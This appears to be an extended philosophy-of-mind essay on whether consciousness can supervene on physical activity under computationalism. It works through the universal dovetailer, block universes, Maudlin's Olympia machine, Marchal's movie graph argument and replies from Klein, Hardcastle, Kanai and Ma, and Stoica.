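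Even with a physical dovetailer, we have to choose between the machine's clock and Alice's. Between her steps 101 and 102, the machine carries out 100 steps of other programs. If her state at each moment depends only on what the machine is doing then, her toothache comes in flashes separated by ever longer gaps, though by her own clock it is continuous. Anyone who accepted that the teleported traveller misses nothing during a year in transit should go by Alice's clock too. It is then harder to insist that her experience must match the dates of events outside her world.

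### Block universes

Many people who believe in the physical universe don't think it changes as a whole either. In a block universe, the past, present and future all equally exist. LizR's *Block Universes* (2014) explained the idea as treating time as a dimension, which Newtonian physics already allowed. Special relativity strengthened the case because observers in relative motion can disagree about the order of some events, so physics doesn't pick out one present moment for everyone.

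(Relativity also makes Maudlin's "at that time" a little vague. If two observers pass each other at half the speed of light, they disagree by less than a nanosecond about which events at opposite ends of a brain are simultaneous. For a computer as wide as our galaxy, they could disagree by tens of thousands of years.)

Some members of the Everything List objected that nothing could change in a block universe. LizR replied that to change is to be different at different times. The Earth's path around the galaxy is a fixed spiral in space-time, but the Earth is still in different places at different times.

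Standish's argument also applies to the block. If Sam has a toothache at 12:05 and feels fine at 12:30, the block contains both experiences. The experiences differ but the block is the same for both, so consciousness doesn't supervene on the block as a whole. Two people with different experiences in the same universe would show the same thing.

A materialist will answer that Sam's experience at 12:05 depends on his brain at 12:05, which is only a small part of the block. That is a good answer, and a computationalist can likewise say that Alice's experience at a given moment depends on particular steps in her thread. It would be inconsistent to accept the first answer and reject the second merely because the trace doesn't change.

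The parity between the block and the trace is limited, because the parts of the block are physical events with dates and the parts of the trace are not. A critic can still object that the trace is abstract, but this is a different objection from saying that it does not change.

Bruce Kellett drew a similar comparison in LizR's 2015 thread about the movie graph argument. He claimed that only the states matter to consciousness, not how fast they go by, and that they might even be static. Standish replied that Kellett must then have no problem with a conscious recording. Kellett answered that if we take the block universe seriously, "we are nothing more than conscious recordings!" Standish agreed that this was a fair point.

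This was a short exchange on a mailing list, and Standish didn't discuss what it implied for the dovetailer. He had just said he had no opinion on whether recordings could be conscious. But after accepting the comparison, he can hardly object that the trace doesn't change. Kellett arguably concedes too much by using the word "recording". One frame of a film doesn't produce the next, but in a block universe, as LizR pointed out in 2014, the laws of physics constrain each state to follow the last. In this respect the block is more like a computation laid out in full than like a film of one.

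The same test applies to the quantum multiverse of the many-worlds interpretation, which LizR called a "block multiverse". Standish thinks of the multiverse as a physical quantum computer in which every possible human experience occurs somewhere. It therefore contains Alice with her toothache and Alice without it, both at different times and at the same time on different branches. By Standish's reasoning, consciousness can't supervene on the multiverse as a whole.

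This is awkward for him, because he concludes that physical and computational supervenience are compatible only if we live in a multiverse. His claims are consistent if the physical base of an experience is only part of the multiverse. But then he is choosing a part as the base, just as the computationalist chooses a thread.

### Order and time capsules

None of this explains why life feels like moving through time. David Nyman raised this question in the *Block Universes* thread, using Max Tegmark's word "frog" for an observer inside the block. He accepted the block view but wondered why a series of momentary frogs, each stuck at its own moment, should feel like one frog whose moment keeps changing.

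LizR answered that memory makes us imagine we are extended in time. Nyman objected that memory could make each momentary frog believe it had a history, but that frog's memories would never grow. He seems right that memory explains the belief in a past more easily than the impression that the present is moving on.

In the 2015 discussion, Brent Meeker proposed that consciousness requires only an ordering of states, because movement is just ordering in time and time isn't fundamental. He added that the states must overlap if nothing else orders them. For example, if one state includes memory a, another a and b, and a third a, b and c, we can order them by which states include the others' memories. To tell which end comes first, we need a further principle, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which Meeker invoked. Forgetting complicates this ordering, since a later state might contain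 only b, c and d.

On Alice's thread, the program orders the states, so a computationalist doesn't have to reconstruct the order from her memories. But order alone doesn't determine how long anything feels. In the version of her program that idles on every second step, her toothache takes twice as many steps but wouldn't feel longer to her, because her thoughts and the clock in her room would slow down equally. So to explain felt duration, Meeker's proposal needs a measure that depends on what the states contain, such as how many heartbeats or thoughts Alice registers.

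Kellett preferred an idea he took from *The End of Time*, a book by the physicist Julian Barbour. As Kellett remembered it, each state is complete in itself and contains a "time capsule" that creates the illusion that time is passing. A state of Alice's brain might contain traces of a toothache that has just faded, and for her, the toothache's having faded would consist in those traces. Kellett went further than he thought Barbour had, suggesting that the states need no connection with one another. Meeker asked why the accumulation of information wasn't a good enough way to order them. Kellett agreed that it was, but denied that there need to be several states to order.

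If he is right, experience can supervene on static states, since different experiences go with different capsules. But then nothing guarantees that the past recorded in a capsule ever happened. The world might have begun last Thursday, with our memories already in place. Kellett saw nothing wrong with this possibility but noted that people tend not to like it.

The idea also requires that a record of a succession can feel like a succession. That is doubtful for experiences like hearing a tune, since remembering the earlier notes while hearing the last one isn't obviously the same as hearing them one after another. If we let a capsule cover a whole second of Alice's life, it would contain an order of its own, which would return us to Meeker's proposal.

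Time capsules fit poorly with computationalism because a single state isn't a computation. For example, an AND program and an OR program can pass through the same state. Meeker himself wrote that a thought requires a long sequence of states. Time capsules fit better with Kelly's (2009) suggestion, in *Consciousness is information?*, that consciousness belongs to the information that computations produce rather than to the computations themselves. That is a different theory from computationalism, which holds that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

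### Programs and processes

A more serious objection to the trace is that it doesn't compute anything. LizR raised a version of it in *Another shot at how spacetime emerges from computational reality* (2013), in reply to a proposal to derive space and time from computation. People generally think of computation as a system going from one state to another over time according to rules. If that is right, a timeless structure may describe a computation without being one.

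Peter Jones, another member of the Everything List, had made the objection in August 2006. He pointed out that "computationalism" can refer to programs or to processes. Most people, he argued, would not say yes to a doctor who proposed to record their brain on tape and leave the tape in a filing cabinet, but he thought a timeless world of mathematical objects could offer nothing more. He considered this intuition stronger than the one behind Maudlin's argument.

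The example isn't quite fair, because the tape holds only one state of a brain, while the trace also holds every later step. But most people would still refuse a tape that recorded the next fifty years of their life in complete detail, and Marchal seems to agree. In LizR's 2015 thread, he guessed that Standish would not say yes to a doctor who offered a recording of his future experiences, perhaps supplied by a time-travelling alien.

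Marchal's reply to Jones is that arithmetic contains computations and not only recordings of them. Jones also rejects this. In an essay he posted to the list in October 2006, in the thread *Re: Numbers, Machine and Father Ted*, he argued that numbers don't exist. A mathematical statement can be true whatever anyone thinks, but it doesn't follow that the statement is about an object. It may be true that Alice's program reaches a certain state at step 100 even if nothing exists that has reached it.

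Jones also denied that mathematics could cause anything in a mind the way one event causes a later one. Mathematics doesn't cause events even in the looser sense in which we might say the laws of nature do. Events would be different if the laws were different, but a mathematical truth could not have been different.

One common reply is that a running program is a physical process and therefore not abstract. Jones discussed this reply in a passage that Nyman quoted in 2009. The reply is a good defence of computers, but it doesn't support the view that consciousness belongs to the trace whether or not a machine runs.

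A better reply comes from the block universe. If time is a dimension, a physical process is also a fixed arrangement of states related by laws. So Jones can't reject the trace merely because all its steps exist equally. He has to say that a process needs causes, or needs to be made of something, and that the trace doesn't meet this requirement. That position is reasonable, and a computationalist who thinks experience depends on real machines can accept it.

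If Jones is right, the finished trace contains no experiences, so Standish has no pair of experiences to compare. The one-observer version of Standish's argument then fails for the trace as well as for a running machine.

### A life in one turn of a crank

In 2020, the philosopher Alexander Pruss described a machine whose computation involves causation but takes no time. He starts from a deterministic brain and replaces its computations with an enormous system of gears. Unlike an ordinary computer, which reuses the same circuits for one result after another, the machine has separate gears for each intermediate result, so the successive steps of a life lie side by side in space.

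Pruss places the machine in a Newtonian world where gears can be perfectly rigid and mesh perfectly, so turning the first gear turns all the others at the same instant. One turn of the crank carries out every computation of a life simultaneously, even though some of the results depend on others.

If computationalism is true, the machine has many years of conscious life without any real succession in time. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or the flow of experience doesn't require real time.

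One commenter, Ian, doubted that frictionless gears could compute, because a memory element has to lose some energy to settle into a new state. Pruss replied that the friction need only be low enough for the crank to move everything at once, and that his machine uses logic without memory elements. A computationalist could instead object that no real gear is perfectly rigid, but this helps only if computationalism is a claim about worlds with our laws of physics. Someone who holds that the right computation is enough in every possible world has to accept the example.

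The example separates causation from time, which Maudlin and Jones both treat as going together. The gears form a causally connected physical system, unlike the trace. But Alice's toothache and her relief would accompany the same turn of the crank. If the base were whatever the whole machine does during that turn, both experiences would have the same base. They have different bases only if we assign them to different gears, and this is again a difference between parts rather than a change over time.

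Pruss admits that his argument may confuse real time with external time. If the causal order inside a thing can constitute an internal time that is just as real, then the gears have a succession of their own. He thinks this would require the gears to be a single substance with a unified form, not just a heap of parts. A computationalist who accepts internal time could reject his conclusion while still holding that a whole life takes place in one turn of the crank.

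In a comment on his own post, Pruss tried to show that causal order isn't enough. His example is a conscious computer named Alice. She thinks about calculus for four days, and then an operator backs up her memory. On day 5 she thinks about the foundations of mathematics, and on day 6 about group theory. The operator then restores the backup, and on day 7 she thinks about foundations again. Pruss says that day 7 comes after day 6 in her experience, although nothing computed on day 6 affects day 7. If thinking about foundations had been unpleasant on day 5, she would be rational to dread the restoration at the end of day 6.

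This example is less convincing than the gears. On day 7 Alice remembers only the calculus, so by Meeker's test day 7 belongs immediately after day 4, just as day 5 does. If matching runs share one experience, as Standish and Papaioannou suggested, days 5 and 7 are the same experience. Whether she should dread the restoration depends on whether she survives it, and a computationalist may think the Alice of day 6 has no next day.

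### If time really passes

Pruss suggested aiming his argument at A-theorists, who hold that the present is objectively special and that time really passes. He thought they could recognise only one objective timeline, so they couldn't appeal to a time internal to the gears. He concluded that they would have to be dualists, or at least reject computationalism.

The parity with the block universe also fails for A-theorists. They think that the universe itself changes and that Alice feels time passing because it is passing, so they can say that the trace lacks something that every real experience has.

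LizR argued that real passage doesn't help to explain the feeling that time passes. Presentists are A-theorists who believe that only the present exists, so they can't use the past to explain that feeling. On their view, Alice's sense that her toothache has just stopped must come from the present state of her brain, and a brain in a block universe could be in the same state. But Craig Weinberg complained in the same thread that the block view leaves our experience of change unexplained. Everett, Latham and Miller investigate in *Locating Temporal Passage in a Block World* whether a block universe might contain passage after all.

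An A-theorist can grant LizR's point about memory and still insist that an experience has to happen, and that happening is more than having a place in an order. On this view, the trace contains no experiences. But the same reasoning implies that nobody in a block universe could feel a toothache, even if their brain went through the same states as ours.

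## Can experience differ when the physical activity is the same?

During rounds 101 to 200 of the toy schedule, the same machine activity accompanies Alice's toothache and Bob's music. A computationalist could accept this, but would have to give up physical supervenience, the claim that a difference in experience requires a difference in physical activity.

Computationalists have a reason, unrelated to dovetailers, to give up the claim that experience can't differ when the physical activity is the same. As the AND and OR programs illustrate, which computation a machine performs depends partly on what it would do with other inputs. If experience depends on the computation, it depends partly on things that never happen. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, describes the difficulty as a conflict between the claims that consciousness supervenes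 on activity and that computation supervenes on structure.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, cites Klein's remark that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. We would not expect a drug to put a patient to sleep if it blocked only neurons that were going to stay silent anyway, which makes it plausible that experience does not change when the physical activity stays the same.

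### Olympia

Maudlin turned the difficulty into an argument in 1989. He starts from three claims:

1. For any conscious state, such as a toothache, there is a program π and a tape τ such that any machine running π on τ has that state while it runs.
2. A system has the state only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Experience at a time depends only on physical activity at that time.

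The third claim, his premise about simultaneous events, implies that an object can't give a system an experience or take one away without interacting with it.

Maudlin then asks how little a machine has to do to run π. He begins with Klara, a machine that runs it. Klara could be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork that might have to be as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 or a 0 by being full or empty.

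The run on τ is fixed, so an engineer can work out in advance which trough Klara visits at each step and put the troughs in that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, the engineer adds another trough further along and connects the two with a pipe, so they fill and empty together. Klara then only has to move one place to the right at each step.

An arm that travels along the row can now do the same job. A hose on the arm fills empty troughs, and a barrier keeps the water out of any trough that should stay as it is. To empty a trough, the arm knocks against a rod attached to the drain plug. Here are four steps, modelled on Maudlin's drawing:

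| Step | Trough | Water on arrival | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Full | Empties it |
| 1 | B | Full | Nothing |
| 2 | C | Empty | Fills it |
| 3 | A again, by way of the pipe | Empty | Fills it |

The arm makes every change that π requires on τ, in the right order. But it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs. If it computes anything, it computes a constant function, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

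The last stage of the construction restores the missing responses. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the water level expected at that step. In the example, the floats are up at steps 0 and 1 and down at steps 2 and 3. The arm releases each latch as it passes. Beside each trough is a copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would be in at that step. A block of wood between the copy's gears holds it still, and a chain connects the block to the float. One more copy takes over when the arm reaches the end, so four steps need five copies. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia, after the automaton in a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann.

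Suppose trough C unexpectedly holds water at step 2. When the arm releases the latch, the float rises and pulls the block out of the copy of Klara. The copy starts running from step 2 and reads the full trough, while another chain stops the arm. Olympia therefore does what π requires on any tape. On τ, however, no float moves, no chain tightens, and every copy of Klara stays frozen.

By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache when it runs on τ. But the only activity is the arm moving along the troughs, and the same movement without the copies involves no toothache. So two systems with the same activity differ in experience, which contradicts the third claim. Maudlin thinks a computationalist can't give up either of the first two claims, so he concludes that no computational theory of consciousness is possible.

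Standish imagines a switch that connects the idle copies to the rest of the machine. If responses to other inputs matter, flipping the switch turns consciousness on or off, although the machine does the same thing either way. Standish says Maudlin's argument tacitly assumes that Olympia is too simple to be conscious. This isn't quite fair to Maudlin, who grants that troughs and hoses might have toothaches for all he knows. The second claim is his reason for denying that the arm has a toothache, and he states it openly and attributes it to computationalism.

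### Blocks, rust and pinball

A computationalist could reply that connecting the copies changes the physical activity because it changes what would have happened. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons. The missing pins might have changed the ball's path if we had launched it differently, but they don't affect what actually happens. He adds that if we could count anything we liked as a difference in activity, a dualist could count differences between souls.

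He also describes smaller changes to Olympia. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy, where it touches nothing. If a float pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam against the metal. Because Olympia can then no longer respond properly to other tapes, a computationalist has to say that it no longer has a toothache. In another, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled on them. The computationalist has to say that the toothache vanishes at that point, though the arm moves as it always did. If π includes complaining about the pain, the complaints would continue.

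Maudlin also gives an example about brains. Suppose a perfect scanner shows the same neurons firing in exactly the same way on two occasions. Before the second occasion, someone cut a connection between neurons that didn't fire either time. Researchers would infer that the person's experience was the same, but a computationalist must allow that the person might have been unconscious the second time.

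The computationalist can consistently accept all this by holding that experience supervenes on the machine's whole physical state, including its idle parts. Two physically identical machines would still have the same experiences, so this is a form of materialism, though not the form Standish means when he says materialism requires physical supervenience. Maudlin agrees that what would have happened depends on the whole physical state, but objects that this doesn't explain how a piece of metal that touches nothing could make a toothache disappear.

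The reply also weakens a popular argument for computationalism, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that send the same signals. The argument relies on the intuition that only the pattern of activity matters. People who give the reply can't easily rely on that intuition, because they accept that an untouched piece of metal can remove a toothache without changing the activity.

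### Filming an artificial brain

Marchal's movie graph argument, which he first presented in Toulouse in 1988, leads to the same conflict using a film instead of the arm. In Standish's version, an artificial brain is a network of parts that are embedded in a glass plate and signal to one another with light. A camera films the network during a conscious experience.

Someone then cuts some of the connections and projects the film onto the plate. Light from the projector triggers each disconnected part when its neighbours would have, so every part goes through the same states as before. By physical supervenience, the experience is the same. We can keep cutting until no connections are left. The plate now contributes nothing, so we can remove it and keep only the film.

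In *MGA 3*, a message to the Everything List, Marchal (2008) gives two ways to continue. His subject is a dreaming woman, also called Alice. One way relies on the principle that removing a part makes no difference to a process that doesn't use it. Someone who only ever uses 990 of a computer's thousand processors can get rid of the other ten. If Alice doesn't use neurons X, Y and Z during a maths exam, removing them affects neither her answers nor her experience. Marchal argues that a hole in the screen likewise doesn't affect anything outside the hole, so we can enlarge the hole until there is no screen. He says the same of the film and asks whether Alice's dream really depends on projecting an empty one.

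The other argument imagines a planet where train passengers watch films through the window. The frames stand beside the railway line, each with its own lamp, and passengers see them pass at 24 frames per second. Nobody needs to watch the film for Alice to dream, so we can remove the train. Marchal thinks we can then remove the lamps too, in which case her dream would have to supervene on a completely inert row of still pictures.

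Standish gets to the stationary film with a shorter argument. Motion is relative, so a film moving past an observer is equivalent to an observer moving past a film. The dream would then occur if and only if someone was moving past the film, which he calls absurd.

These last stages are much weaker than the first. Physical supervenience links only systems with the same activity, and a film with holes in it doesn't produce the same light as a complete one. A row of pictures beside a railway reproduces even less of the activity. Someone who believes in physical supervenience can therefore say that the dream stops somewhere along the way. Marchal's principle about useless parts doesn't rule this out, because if the flickering light produces the dream, the film that produces the light is not useless. The relativity of motion doesn't rule it out either, because a projector needs the film to move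 past the lamp, and an observer who runs past a stationary film doesn't move it relative to the lamp.

Marchal's argument may not need the stationary film, because the projected film already poses a problem by only describing a computation. Maudlin makes a similar point about Arnold Zuboff's story in which devices stimulate a brain's scattered neurons at exactly the right times. The neurons no longer run the same program, because each would fire regardless of what the others did.

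But it doesn't follow that the film isn't conscious, because computational supervenience implies nothing about systems that perform a different computation or none. To get a contradiction, Marchal also needs Maudlin's second claim, that only a nontrivial computation can be conscious. Marchal warns against defending this claim on the grounds that the film lacks the right responses to other inputs, because an engineer could give the film idle copies of the brain, as Maudlin did for the arm.

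Bruno Marchal (2015) thinks the two arguments prove the same thing, that computationalism and physical supervenience are incompatible. Maudlin leans towards giving up computationalism, while Marchal keeps it and leans towards giving up materialism. Since Marchal attaches consciousness to computations, he thinks a brain only makes it more probable that a consciousness will manifest itself in a particular history.

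Marchal's choice goes further than the conflict requires. Someone can deny that experience depends only on physical activity and still hold that it depends on physical structure, so that a toothache requires a machine with the right idle parts. The problem of the rusting chains remains for that view, but Marchal has to explain how a computation can have an experience when nothing carries it out.

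### If the recording is conscious

Bruce Kellett accepted that the film reproduces Alice's experience but denied that this shows that matter is unnecessary. In a passage that Marchal quotes, Kellett pointed out that the film and the projector are as physical as the original brain. In his view, the projector replaces the brain much as the doctor's computer does, except that the computer can produce a wider range of experiences.

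This is a good answer to the claim that matter plays no role. It also keeps physical supervenience but gives up Maudlin's second claim. Kellett has to say that a machine can be conscious without computing anything of interest, so computation may be one way of producing experience but is not essential to it.

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle reaches a similar position while defending computational theories against Maudlin. She compares Olympia with a machine that multiplies water levels. Suppose one of the numbers always happens to be zero. The machine then only ever knocks out stoppers, and only idle apparatus makes it a multiplier rather than a device that always outputs zero. By Maudlin's reasoning, no computational theory of multiplication would be possible, which Hardcastle finds hard to believe.

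She argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with a particular computation. When a machine multiplies seven by zero, that computation supervenes on what the machine does at the time. Running a multiplication program also involves what the machine would do with other numbers, so it doesn't supervene on that activity. Likewise, a particular conscious state supervenes on current activity, but being a conscious system requires the capacity for other states.

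Hardcastle accepts that the bare arm therefore has conscious states, although it isn't a conscious system. She says the same of some leaves that the wind briefly blows into a pattern matching the state of her brain that morning. So she doesn't show that Maudlin's three claims are compatible, because under the second, an arm that computes a constant function can't have any conscious states.

Her comparison is also less reassuring than it seems, because whether the machine "really" multiplied seven by zero is largely a question of how to describe it, but whether a toothache occurred is not. She identifies having a particular conscious state with producing the right output for the input, and a simple lookup table could do that. The distinction between states and systems works better for capacities such as intelligence. Maudlin considers applying it to them and objects that capacities are shown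 in particular acts. Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the extra pieces of metal out of the way and stupidly with them in place, though its movements would be the same.

Standish instead argues that the film exists only because the original brain went through the experience, and that replaying it doesn't produce another conscious moment. On this view, Alice's dream belongs to the original process. Marchal objects by asking what the dream supervenes on at the time and place of the replay. Standish answers that the replay doesn't attach the dream to that time and place.

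In a message quoted by Marchal, Standish imagines that the random motion of molecules happens to produce a recording that has no original. If the universe runs enough of the dovetailer, the conscious moment exists regardless of the recording. If the universe is too small for that, he has no answer and thinks intuition is no longer a reliable guide.

### What counts as running the program?

A computationalist who wants to avoid the conclusion that recordings can be conscious can question Maudlin's account of what it takes to run π. Klein proposes an account based on dispositions, which are tendencies, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck. The glass arguably keeps this tendency even when it is packed in foam. On Klein's account, the activity of computation depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. A system can run a program on some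 inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

This deals with the pieces of metal and the rusty chains. They affect only what would happen on other tapes, so Olympia performs the same stretch of computation on τ with or without them. But the copies of Klara also affect only what would happen on other tapes. If they are superfluous too, then either the bare arm is computing and has a toothache, or it isn't computing because of something about the arm itself, which adding idle copies can't change.

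In later work, Klein favours denying that Olympia is the right kind of machine. Standish reports that Klein classifies it as an oracle machine, which can consult a source of ready-made answers. Olympia's source is the output of Klara's run, built into the rods and barriers. Klein grants that such a machine computes, but he distinguishes it from ordinary Turing machines even if it would behave like one on other inputs. A computationalist can then say that the right program is enough for consciousness only if the machine works out each step instead of looking it up.

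*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) rejects the idea that only activity matters. Suppose a heap of switches, connected by a tangle of wires, runs a simple grid-based program. Because the switches aren't arranged in a grid, their activity alone reveals little about the program. We also have to trace which switches affect which others. The paper nevertheless allows that a computer may compute something, and perhaps be conscious, even if it would malfunction on incorrect input. But it denies that a machine is conscious if it replays the right activity without checking for errors at each step.

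We could build a machine of this intermediate kind by removing every copy of Klara from Olympia and having the floats stop the arm when the water level is wrong. Each trough would need only a float and a switch, which is far less machinery than a copy of Klara. But Maudlin's problem still arises on a smaller scale. If one of the switches rusts, the machine no longer checks that trough, even though the switch never had to operate on τ.

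Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept Olympia as an objection to naive forms of computationalism. In earlier work, they defined a machine's functional states by its outputs. Let b_x(w) be the output that a machine in state x would give after the sequence of inputs w. States x and y count as the same functional state when

b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w

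By this test, a machine that works out its answers and a table that stores them can have the same functional structure. Kanai and Ma now think consciousness probably depends on more than this. Their new definition also covers how changing each relevant internal part would affect the others.

Klara and Olympia differ under this definition. Shifting some of Klara's gears at step 1 may alter how it treats trough C at step 2. Olympia's arm carries only its position from step to step, so there is no corresponding change to make. A machine can therefore satisfy Maudlin's definition of running π without having Klara's internal organisation, so a computationalist can reject his first claim as he uses it. Maudlin leaves room for such a theory, since he allows that a computational structure might be necessary for consciousness, provided that the machine's activity itself supports the right responses.

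The new definition deals with Olympia but not with idle parts in general. Klara presumably has gears that it doesn't use on τ, and someone could hang a piece of metal beside one of them. Kanai and Ma say that a system implements a computation only if it makes the right transitions for every input and disturbance for which the computation is defined. The metal would change how Klara responds to some of these, so Kanai and Ma would have to allow that it could change Klara's experience. Klein's idea of running a program on only some inputs would avoid this. The two proposals seem to work best together, with Kanai and Ma's excluding replays and Klein's making unused gears irrelevant.

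### Other branches and other surroundings

Standish questions whether the idle copies are idle. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the same machine runs with other inputs in other branches of the multiverse. Even if the program takes no input, errors and noise will produce the other states in some branches. The copies of Klara are then active in those branches, and hanging metal between their gears changes what happens there. Olympia's physical activity across the multiverse therefore differs depending on whether the metal is present.

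This restores physical supervenience, but only by letting events in one branch determine whether someone in another has a toothache. Maudlin requires the parts of an experience's physical basis to be causally connected, but separate branches barely interact. A jammed gear in another branch seems no more able to remove a toothache than a piece of metal in this one.

Marchal raises a different objection in the mailing-list thread *computationalism and supervenience*. He thinks a physical multiverse wouldn't help unless it made us impossible to compute, and a computer can simulate quantum mechanics. Presumably one could then build an Olympia that replayed an entire multiverse, with idle copies that no branch activated.

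Standish also suggests that a computation may be conscious only if it receives inputs from an environment that is not itself computed. This solution doesn't depend on whether the multiverse exists. He thinks observers in the dovetailer meet the condition, because first-person indeterminacy makes what they observe random. Dreaming animals meet it too, because their brains contain noise. Maudlin's machine runs on a fixed tape, so it would not be conscious to begin with.

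The suggestion has the awkward consequence that Alice's program would be unconscious when rerun on a recording of its random inputs. It would receive the same bits and take the same steps as before, and only the source of the bits would differ. A patient who says yes to the doctor would therefore have to consider whether anyone might rerun the program.

Another reply draws on Brent Meeker's view that thoughts get their meaning from their context. If Alice's dream of a car depends on her past dealings with cars, a film of her brain leaves out part of what the dream supervenes on. Olympia's arm also lacks the relevant history, because it has never had a tooth. This explains why a replay might not be about anything, but it is less clear that a toothache has to be about something to hurt.

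A contribution to the 2006 discussion *computationalism and supervenience* responds to this kind of appeal to the environment. If computationalism is true, nobody can distinguish driving a car from driving a virtual car in a sufficiently detailed simulation. An engineer can therefore include the surroundings in the program, then film or replay the whole simulation. The argument still applies when the supervenience base includes the environment, though it requires a larger machine.

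In the discussion of Marchal's message, Meeker also objected that the film depends on being able to cut a process into frozen moments without losing anything that matters for time. Brain processes are distributed and run in parallel, so there may be no single series of frames that captures them. When Abram Demski pointed out that relativity has no universal clock, Marchal admitted that this was a small weakness in the railway version. The weakness doesn't affect Olympia, whose program runs one step at a time.

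### When structure is not enough

Computationalists who give up the view that consciousness supervenes on physical activity usually hold that it supervenes on some kind of structure instead. Stoica (2024), in *Are observers reducible to structures?*, argues that consciousness cannot supervene on any structure.

Physicists can describe the same state of the world using different basic quantities, such as the positions of particles or their momenta. Many of these redescriptions leave the laws of physics in the same form. Stoica argues that any structure that can occur in one description, including the structure of a brain, can occur in others.

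Suppose someone remembers a table in the corner of the kitchen, and the table is there. In another description of the same state, there is an exactly similar brain structure with the same memory, but its surroundings are different. Stoica argues that all possible surroundings are equally common across the descriptions. If μ₁ is the measure of those that fit the memory and μ₂ the measure of those that don't, the probability that the memory is correct is

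μ₁ / (μ₁ + μ₂)

This is the same as the chance of guessing correctly. If the table could be in any of four corners, only a quarter of the structures would remember the right corner. But we do know things about our surroundings, so Stoica concludes that only some of these structures are observers, and that an observer is more than its structure. He says the argument also applies to classical physics.

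If Stoica is right, the same structure can occur with or without a conscious observer. Since a computation is a structure, consciousness would not supervene on computation either, so his view doesn't help a computationalist who has given up physical supervenience.

Stoica's redescriptions are harder to dismiss as arbitrary labels than those that turn a rock into a computer, because he uses only redescriptions that keep the laws the same. It is more promising to challenge his assumption that all surroundings count equally, which he defends by saying that any other measure would favour some descriptions over others. Someone who takes computations to be basic can reject this assumption, because Standish's measure over the dovetailer gives short programs more weight. If programs that simulate orderly worlds with reliable memories tend to be shorter, most of the weight could fall on observers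 who know something. Nobody has shown that it does, and Kellett's worry about people floating around the room gives a reason to doubt it.

### Alice and Bob again

Giving up physical supervenience doesn't by itself answer Standish's argument about the dovetailer. Olympia's activity is the same with and without the copies, but the computation is different, so a computationalist can attribute the difference in experience to the computation. A computationalist can't explain the dovetailer case this way, because the whole computation and the idle parts are the same for Alice and Bob.

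Whether a reply to Olympia or the film also works for the dovetailer depends on whether it gives Alice and Bob different bases:

| Reply | What an experience depends on | Alice and Bob in one dovetailer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the idle parts | The machine's whole physical state | Same base, so no answer |
| Standish's multiverse | Activity in all branches | Same base, so no answer |
| Meeker's context | A program and its surroundings | An answer only if the base also includes each person's place in them |
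| Kellett's recordings | A sequence of physical states | An answer only if each person has their own states |
| Hardcastle's particular computations | The calculation at hand | Different calculations, so an answer |
| Klein's dispositions | An episode of computation | An answer if one machine can host several episodes |
| Marchal's computations | The computation itself | Different computations, so an answer |

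The successful replies all apply physical supervenience to parts of the physical activity, as Kellett's case illustrates. If a single film recorded both Alice's brain and Bob's, the whole film would accompany two different experiences, just as the dovetailer does. Kellett would have to assign each experience to a different part of the picture, but he could keep physical supervenience by applying it to those parts.

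Maudlin concludes that running the right program isn't enough for consciousness. This would also avoid the puzzle, because we would have no reason to think that the dovetailer contains any experiences. Stoica's argument has a similar effect, because Alice's thread might have the right structure without anyone feeling the toothache.

Marchal does not seem to have replied directly to Standish's argument about the dovetailer, but we can infer a reply from his published view. He uses the dovetailer to define the space of all computations, and attaches consciousness to computations within that space. He can therefore agree with Standish that consciousness doesn't supervene on the dovetailer as a whole, because his view doesn't require it to. This reply doesn't depend on his rejection of physical supervenience. That rejection allows Alice's computation to have an experience without a machine, but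 her experience differs from Bob's because their computations are different.
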